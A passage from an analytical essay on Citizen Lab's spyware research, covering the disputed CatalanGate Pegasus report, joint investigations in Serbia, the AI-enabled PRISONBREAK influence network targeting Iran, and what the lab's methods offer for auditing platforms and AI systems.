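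Attackers had used Pegasus against 63 of them and Candiru's spyware against four, two of whom were targeted with both. The lab found forensic evidence that Pegasus had infected the phones of 51 people. For the other 12 Pegasus targets, it had evidence only of an attempt, such as a text message with a malicious link. The targets included lawyers, MEPs and every Catalan president since 2010. The lab counted one of the presidents, Carles Puigdemont, only because the operator had targeted his wife, staff and associates. It suspected that the true number of victims was much higher, because about 80% of phones in Spain run Android, on which its tools are worse at detecting Pegasus.

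Citizen Lab wrote that "strong circumstantial evidence suggests a nexus with Spanish authorities", but did not conclusively attribute the attacks. The targets and timing matched Spain's interests. One fake message contained part of the target's real tax number. Spain's intelligence agency, the CNI, was reportedly an NSO customer, and the lab doubted that a foreign government would risk such a long campaign against prominent people in Spain.

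The most detailed criticism is *The Pegasus spyware scandal* (2023) by Olivas Osuna, a political scientist at UNED, a university in Madrid. It was published by Jordi Cañas, an MEP for Ciudadanos, a party that opposes Catalan independence. Olivas Osuna wants the University of Toronto to retract the report, but says that assessing whether Spain spied on the participants is beyond his scope. His criticisms of the research could therefore all be correct even if Spain did hack the phones.

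Cañas and five other MEPs sent the university a long list of questions on May 11, 2022. Deibert and Lorraine Ferris, who oversees research compliance at the university, replied two days later. Ferris had put the questions to the lab and forwarded Deibert's answers, so the university's reply was the lab's own. According to Olivas Osuna, more than a hundred researchers have asked for an independent investigation, and the university has refused to review the case.

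Relations got worse in November 2022, when a European Parliament committee on spyware withdrew an invitation for Olivas Osuna to speak at a hearing on Spain. Cañas writes in the foreword to the review that this followed a letter from Deibert and others accusing Olivas Osuna and another expert of lacking technical knowledge, promoting conspiracy theories and taking part in harassment. Even if the lab had good grounds for complaint, answering him at the hearing would have made it look more confident in its evidence.

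### Recruitment and the role of Elies Campo

The lab found participants by snowball sampling, in which people already in a study suggest others. Olivas Osuna objects that the lab did not explain its criteria and apparently examined only the phones of independence supporters. He also sees "very strong evidence" that political parties filtered the cases before the lab saw them.

Ferris and Deibert answered that the ethics board had approved the recruitment method, and that no Catalan party or independence organisation had taken part in the technical analysis or the writing, though such groups could refer people and help them share data. The MEPs also asked whether the board knew that two parties were collecting and filtering suspicious messages. Deibert repeated his description of snowball sampling, which does not answer the question. He declined, on privacy grounds, to say how many devices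 the lab had examined or whether any belonged to opponents of independence, though it is hard to see how a total would identify anyone.

The critics are largely right about the sample. Researchers who start with independence supporters and ask them for more names will mostly find independence supporters, so the result cannot show what share of Catalan politicians the operator hacked, or that it left other parties alone. But the sampling bias does not explain the spyware found on the phones.

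Campo, a former employee of the messaging company Telegram, helped to organise the outreach and is one of the report's eight authors. Olivas Osuna calls him "a pro-independence activist" and a presumed victim, and says he had no research experience, no completed degree and, for most of the investigation, no affiliation with the lab. The lab had disclosed some of this in its report, which lists Campo as a target of Candiru and both his parents as victims of Pegasus, and mentions his work on the outreach in a footnote.

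Deibert replied that Campo had worked under his supervision and that of John Scott-Railton, another author. The lab regularly asks people trusted by a community to contact its members, which takes no special technical skill. Marczak had validated all the forensic analysis. Deibert saw no conflict of interest.

He had a good reason to use Campo, since people who fear surveillance may not hand their phone data to a stranger. But Campo was both an author and a target, which gave him a personal stake in the findings, and a footnote was not a prominent enough place to explain his role. The charge mainly concerns who entered the study and how the lab presented it. Campo's involvement could have affected the evidence of infection only if someone had tampered with the phones or the data. Olivas Osuna wants independent experts to rule this out, but he does not claim to have shown that it happened.

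### Whether Pegasus had infected the phones

Other charges do concern the infections. Olivas Osuna writes that the findings "are not replicable" and that nobody has independently validated them. He complains that the lab reported no control group and no chain of custody (a record of who handled the evidence and when). He also accuses Deibert of refusing to consider that the test might give false positives.

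According to Ferris and Deibert, others could replicate the results if they had the data extracted from the phones, but the lab cannot share that data without the participants' consent. This is a good reason for withholding it, but it leaves outsiders unable to repeat the analysis. Without the total number of phones examined, readers also can't work out how many false positives to expect. If a test wrongly flagged one clean phone in a hundred and the lab had examined 1,000 clean phones, it would have flagged about ten of them as infected. Nobody has shown that the lab's test makes such errors.

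Four participants gave their phone data to Amnesty International's Security Lab, which used its own method to confirm that Pegasus had infected all four phones. Amnesty International's *Spain* describes this as peer review. However, these were only four of 51 cases, the Citizen Lab chose them, and Amnesty campaigns against spyware abuse. Deibert said he wanted cases that had several types of evidence and fitted Amnesty's focus on civil society.

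The Dubai case provided a more neutral check, as the court appointed an independent expert, Alastair Beresford, to review Marczak's findings. He said the overall approach "appears sound" and confirmed much of the technical detail. His review supports the lab's method, though not its result for any particular Catalan phone.

Further examinations followed in Spain. Assemblea Nacional Catalana and UNPO's *Pegasus Submission* (2026), addressed to United Nations experts, states that the Catalan police and Evidentia, which supplied evidence to the court, also found infections among members of the Assemblea, including Sònia Urpí, whose phone Amnesty had checked. The Assemblea is an interested party, as an independence organisation whose members were among the targets, but the submission also reports two cases that went badly for its members. The police could not obtain forensic evidence that Pegasus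 had infected Jordi Domingo's phone, and analysts found only suspicious texts on Arià Bayé's. Judges provisionally closed both cases.

Those two failures are consistent with the lab's report, which lists both men as targeted but not confirmed as infected. They are also relevant to another of Olivas Osuna's complaints, that the lab bundled attempts and infections together. The report's headline figure of 65 does combine them, but a table in the report separates them.

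The lab made one serious mistake. *CatalanGate Report* (Deibert, 2022) explains that on December 15, 2022, the lab discovered that a researcher had confused two people from the same group who had the same initials. The lab had named the MEP Antoni Comín as a victim, but the infected phone belonged to someone else. It could not tell whether Pegasus had also infected the phone Comín used at the time, because he no longer remembered its password.

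Deibert stressed that the error was not a false positive and that the number of infections had not changed. He was right, but for eight months the lab had wrongly told the public that it had found Pegasus on Comín's phone. Amnesty's check could not have caught the error because it covered four other people. The lab has stopped using initials as labels, and a second researcher now checks each owner's name against identifying information in the phone data before publication.

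### Whether Spain was responsible

Olivas Osuna argues that Citizen Lab relied on circumstantial evidence to make "very serious accusations" about who was behind the hacking. He says it did not mention the possibility of lawful surveillance or of spying by Russia or another country. This is partly wrong, because the lab called for an inquiry into how the authorities had authorised the hacking and what judicial oversight applied, and it explained why it doubted that a foreign customer was responsible.

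A weakness in its explanation is that a foreign government may also have been willing to target prominent people in Spain. Cañas's foreword mentions press reports that Morocco may have spied on more than 200 Spanish phones, including the prime minister's. Still, the fake messages in the name of Spanish agencies and the tax number make Spain the more likely culprit in the Catalan cases.

Spain has since acknowledged some surveillance. The government dismissed the head of the CNI in May 2022, which Deibert attributed to fallout from the report. Assemblea Nacional Catalana and UNPO describe later admissions in court proceedings. The CNI acknowledged intercepting the communications of Pere Aragonès, a former Catalan president, in 2019 and 2020 with the Supreme Court's permission. In December 2025 its director confirmed that it had also watched Elisenda Paluzie and Jordi Sànchez, two former presidents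 of the Assemblea. The CNI denied watching Urpí.

These admissions strengthen the case against Spain for three of the people on the lab's list, but they do not include an admission that the CNI used Pegasus on them. According to the two organisations, the authorisations for Paluzie and Sànchez do not mention spyware, and Aragonès's experts found infections outside the period that the court had reportedly approved. In Urpí's case, either the denial is false or somebody other than the CNI infected her phone. In April and June 2026, judges in Barcelona ordered two other Pegasus cases to be reopened.

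The admissions also support one of the critics' points, since a judge had approved some of the surveillance. Olivas Osuna charges that the lab warned participants without considering that this might interfere with such investigations. Under the test that Anstis and colleagues propose, the answer differs from one person to another. Campo's parents were hospital doctors whose devices the operator had probably infected to get at their son, and it is hard to imagine a lawful reason for that. Aragonès's case is less clear. The CNI alleged that he was secretly coordinating protest groups, and the Supreme Court had reportedly approved the interception. That approval would not make Pegasus a proportionate way to watch him. It would have been relevant to the lab's decision to warn him, but it was secret, so the lab could not have taken it into account.

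## The model as a template for auditing platforms and AI

By 2022 the Citizen Lab was no longer the only group doing such work, so Amnesty International could check four of the Catalan phones. Security firms were the first to follow the lab. According to *A tale of two cybers*, they began publishing reports on hacking campaigns, under names such as "Shady RAT" and "Aurora", after GhostNet showed that outsiders could collect such evidence. They adopted the lab's method "but not the substance of reporting" and wrote mainly about cybercrime, economic espionage and sabotage.

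Deibert co-wrote that account, and he told GIJN that GhostNet was "really the first public cyber espionage report anywhere". The order of events supports him. But the reports were also good advertising, so the firms might well have started publishing them without GhostNet.

### Shared investigations in Serbia

Civil-society groups took up the lab's subject as well as its method. In August 2026, twelve people in Serbia contacted the SHARE Foundation, a local digital rights group, after Apple warned them that spyware had targeted their phones. SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) describes how three organisations divided the work:

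- SHARE took in the cases and did the first forensic analysis. On two more phones it found a new version of NoviSpy, an Android spyware that researchers first discovered in Serbia in 2024.
- The Citizen Lab confirmed that Pegasus had infected the iPhone of one member of the student protest movement.
- Amnesty's Security Lab confirmed NoviSpy on the phone of another student, which the police had confiscated when they brought him in for questioning.

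SHARE writes that the two laboratories independently confirmed its findings, but each confirmed a different infection. For 11 of the 14 people on SHARE's list, the only evidence is Apple's warning. Apple sends these warnings only when it is highly confident, and SHARE treats the 11 phones as presumed infected. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports that all 14 people received Apple warnings, whereas SHARE counts 12 warnings and two NoviSpy infections.

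In October the lab and SHARE found a more prominent victim, Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, who supported the students. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports with high confidence that Pegasus had hacked his phone. The Serbian authorities had denied responsibility for earlier attacks and did not immediately comment on this one, according to Associated Press' *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026).

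This arrangement avoids one of the problems in Catalonia, where the person who helped to find participants was also a target and an author. In Serbia a separate organisation, SHARE, found the cases under its own name, although it campaigns against surveillance and is not neutral. The forensic work can also happen outside a university. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) describes two journalists who took their phones straight to Amnesty, which linked the messages they had received to Pegasus. The lab still works with such groups elsewhere. On December 1, 2026, Access Now announced a joint investigation with the lab and FixProject into malware sent to relatives and colleagues of imprisoned Azerbaijani dissidents.

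### What Deibert proposes for AI

In *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, Deibert (2026) told a Canadian parliamentary subcommittee in March that AI would help governments pursue their critics abroad. They can use it to combine hacked data with public information, identify people who post under pseudonyms, and make convincing fake videos of them. He wants Canada to regulate AI, particularly in public agencies, and to stop cooperating on AI with governments known for transnational repression. He says the regulation must include "independent due diligence audits of all tech platforms".

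Deibert devotes one sentence to the audits, asking that they be transparent, accountable and consistent with freedom of speech and access to information. He does not specify who would choose or pay the auditors, or what they could inspect. A due diligence audit normally checks whether a company has looked for risks and acted on them, whereas the lab itself looks for harm that has already happened.

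Deibert welcomes the accounts AI companies have published of how criminals and governments misuse their systems. But the companies also hold a great deal of personal information about their users, and he asks how far they may be complying with secret government orders to hand it over. He offers no evidence that they are. An audit might not answer his question, because the auditor would need to see the orders, and secrecy rules might stop the company from showing them. A law that required audits would have to deal with this explicitly, for example by letting auditors publish the number of orders.

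Deibert doubts that companies will protect their users for long. He cites Anthropic, which the US government designated a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted some military and intelligence uses of its AI. He argues that whatever the courts decide, other companies have seen the consequences of refusing.

### The PRISONBREAK investigation

By then, the lab had itself investigated an AI-enabled campaign. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes PRISONBREAK, the researchers' name for a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Darren Linvill and his team at Clemson University had found the first 37 accounts and referred them to the lab.

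The evidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated is strong. They were nearly silent until January 2025, after which they made 99.5% of their posts. About half had registered with what seemed to be the same uncommon email domain. At least 75% of the posts came from X's desktop site, although X is mainly a phone app, and the posting roughly followed office hours in the Middle East. (The authors write that all the accounts date from 2023, but their own list gives February 2025 for one of them.)

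On June 23, 2025, near the end of a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran. According to Human Rights Watch, the strikes took place between 11:17 a.m. and 12:18 p.m. At 12:05 p.m., one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance, which several international news outlets republished as real. From 12:36 p.m., the accounts told people that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners. One of these posts reached 46,000 views, but hardly anyone saw the others.

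To find out who ran the network, the researchers compared three hypotheses with each piece of evidence. They rated the likelihood of Israeli government involvement, directly or through a contractor, as high. They rated American involvement as medium-high and involvement by any other government as low. They said they could not conclusively attribute the operation.

That caution was justified. The researchers mainly argue that whoever posted the video so quickly must have known about the strike in advance. But the video appeared 48 minutes after the first reported strike, and they concede that a professional group could conceivably have made it in that time. Israel's foreign minister reposted the video, but he may have been fooled, as the news outlets were. The network's apparent coordination with an openly pro-Israeli account is better evidence, as are posts that kept pace with Israel's military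 campaign over several days. Israel is most likely responsible, but the evidence is weaker than the lab's usual evidence that Pegasus infected a particular phone.

Fittarelli and colleagues partly blame social media companies for the difficulty of identifying an operator, because the companies restrict researchers' access to identifying details. For example, the researchers could see only a partly hidden version of the email addresses that X would have in full. The researchers sent X their list of accounts on September 30 and had received no reply when they published.

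The role of AI raises a similar problem. The researchers could tell that several videos were AI-generated because they contained mistakes, such as a singer's neck tattoo that appeared twice in one shot and was missing in another. Such mistakes will become rarer as the tools improve, and researchers can seldom tell from them which company's tool made the video. The company might be able to check in its own records whether its tool was used.

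### Three routes to evidence

Researchers can collect evidence without a company's consent, use access that the company grants, or rely on access that the law requires. The PRISONBREAK team used the first two methods. It gathered public posts and account details by hand, and analysed the accounts at scale using Clemson's access to X data through an authorised third-party platform.

Collecting evidence without the company's consent gives researchers the most independence. NSO could not stop Abdulaziz or the Serbian student from showing their phones to the lab. But researchers see only what reaches the public or the victim, and a company can change its product or sue them.

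Access that a company grants can reveal much more, but the company decides who gets it, on what terms and for how long. Apple's warnings are a limited form of such access. Without them, researchers might never have found several of the Serbian cases. But Apple decides when to send them, and outsiders cannot check whom it missed.

The third route is most developed in the European Union. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets regulators order the largest platforms to give data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. A university lab is well placed to meet these requirements. The law also covers access to public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide that access.

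Legal access has limits. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if complying would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The research must also concern risks in the EU, so a team studying PRISONBREAK, which targeted Iranians, would first have to show that the network posed a risk to Europeans.

Article 37 of the same law separately requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, at their own expense, by an auditor they choose. The law bars firms that have recently done certain other work for the platform, which should prevent the worst conflicts of interest. Still, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid offending the client. Such an auditor would not meet the lab's definition of a digital accountability researcher. Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028, and the independence of those audits will also depend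 on who chooses and pays the auditor.

### What carries over to AI

The lab's findings already reach people who track harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such harm, includes an abridged copy of the lab's PRISONBREAK report, titled *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025). This entry uses the lab's results rather than its methods, but comparing the lab with AI auditors is still useful, whether or not any auditor has learned from the lab.

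Some of the methods would carry over easily. Just as Deibert's student compared websites in China and Toronto, researchers can ask a chatbot the same questions from different countries or accounts and compare the answers. People harmed by a chatbot can also give researchers their conversations, as Abdulaziz gave the lab his text messages. Researchers could then interview them to learn what happened afterwards, which the conversations alone would not show.

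Researchers cannot learn much about an AI model's training this way. Pegasus has to run on the victim's phone, where it may leave traces that the owner can hand over. An AI company's training data, internal tests and unreleased models never reach a user's device. If the company uses a model only internally, or supplies it to an intelligence agency, outsiders have nothing to test. They can examine a model more closely if anyone can download it, but the download may not include a record of its training data.

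Outside testing is also poorly suited to certifying that a system is safe. The lab can prove that Pegasus infected one phone without knowing how many others it infected. An auditor who certifies that an AI company follows its safety rules has to know about the cases nobody complained about, which requires access to the company's records. The company will have to grant this access, or the law will have to require it. Outside researchers would still be a valuable check on the auditors, because one well-documented violation can disprove a finding that the company follows its rules.

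### Legal protection and shared norms

Gathering evidence without a company's consent works only if researchers can bear the legal risk. Anstis and colleagues describe defamation suits as a common way for companies to silence researchers. They want universities to have lawyers who understand this research and will defend it boldly, and they value groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights organisation, that may defend researchers for free. They also see the spread of anti-SLAPP laws as helpful, because these laws help defendants get lawsuits dismissed when they are meant to suppress public debate.

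One of their examples is X's July 2023 suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had studied hate speech on the platform. The case centred on scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages, which X's terms of service prohibit. A federal judge dismissed it in March 2024, partly under California's anti-SLAPP law, and X appealed. Even a weak case can take months to defeat, as Netsweeper's suit against Deibert did.

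Researchers could also face criminal charges. Critics of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, say prosecutors could use it against accountability researchers because it does not specifically protect good-faith security research. The risk would be smaller for someone who reads public posts than for someone who, like the GhostNet team, explores an attacker's server.

Terms of service also create a problem inside the university. Canada's Panel on Research Ethics, which interprets the national rules for university research, has advised researchers not to violate the terms of the platforms they study. Anstis and colleagues object that this helps platforms avoid scrutiny, since scraping is one of the few ways to hold them accountable. They are right that a company should not be able to forbid research on itself through its terms. But some of these terms also protect users,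 who may not want a stranger to copy everything they have posted. An ethics board could allow scraping in the public interest and still require researchers to collect as little personal data as possible.

To settle such questions, Anstis and colleagues propose international norms for spyware investigations, censorship measurement and disinformation research, modelled on the Berkeley Protocol. They hope that drafting the norms together would make researchers less isolated, and that ethics boards, universities and governments would use the norms to judge difficult cases. The same process could produce rules for testing AI systems without permission, although their list does not include AI audits. Norms might help a researcher persuade a judge or an ethics board that the work was responsible, but they would not stop a company from suing.

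### Political pressure on universities

Legal protection is of little use if a government punishes the university or its donors. This is the context of Deibert's remark in January 2026 that a lab like his could not exist in the United States at that time. Citizen Lab also quotes him as saying that its type of research is "under threat like never before". In his March testimony, he accuses the Trump administration of politically motivated investigations and other attacks on universities, philanthropies, law firms and civil-society groups, all of which the lab depends on. The three current funders the lab lists are all American foundations, so this pressure could hurt it even though it is in Toronto.

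The remark is too sweeping if it means that American universities cannot do such research. Linvill's team at Clemson, a public university, found the PRISONBREAK network, and Linvill co-wrote a report that named the US government as the second most likely culprit. But one researcher working with a Canadian lab is much less exposed than an American institution that regularly investigates its own government and depends on federal grants. Deibert is also a fierce critic of the administration, and his remark is an untested political judgement. It is plausible as a warning that founding such a lab in the United States would be hard now.

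Deibert has also urged other countries to put more resources into civil-society watchdogs. According to Citizen Lab's *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (2026), he was responding to a different danger, that the Trump administration might authorise private firms to carry out destructive cyber operations. Such support could make watchdogs like the lab less dependent on American foundations, but more dependent on governments, which they also investigate. A fund that several governments pay into would reduce that risk, because no single donor could cut off a group that had embarrassed it. Deibert told the subcommittee that Canada and several other governments and non-profit organisations already contribute to such a fund for public-interest cybersecurity.
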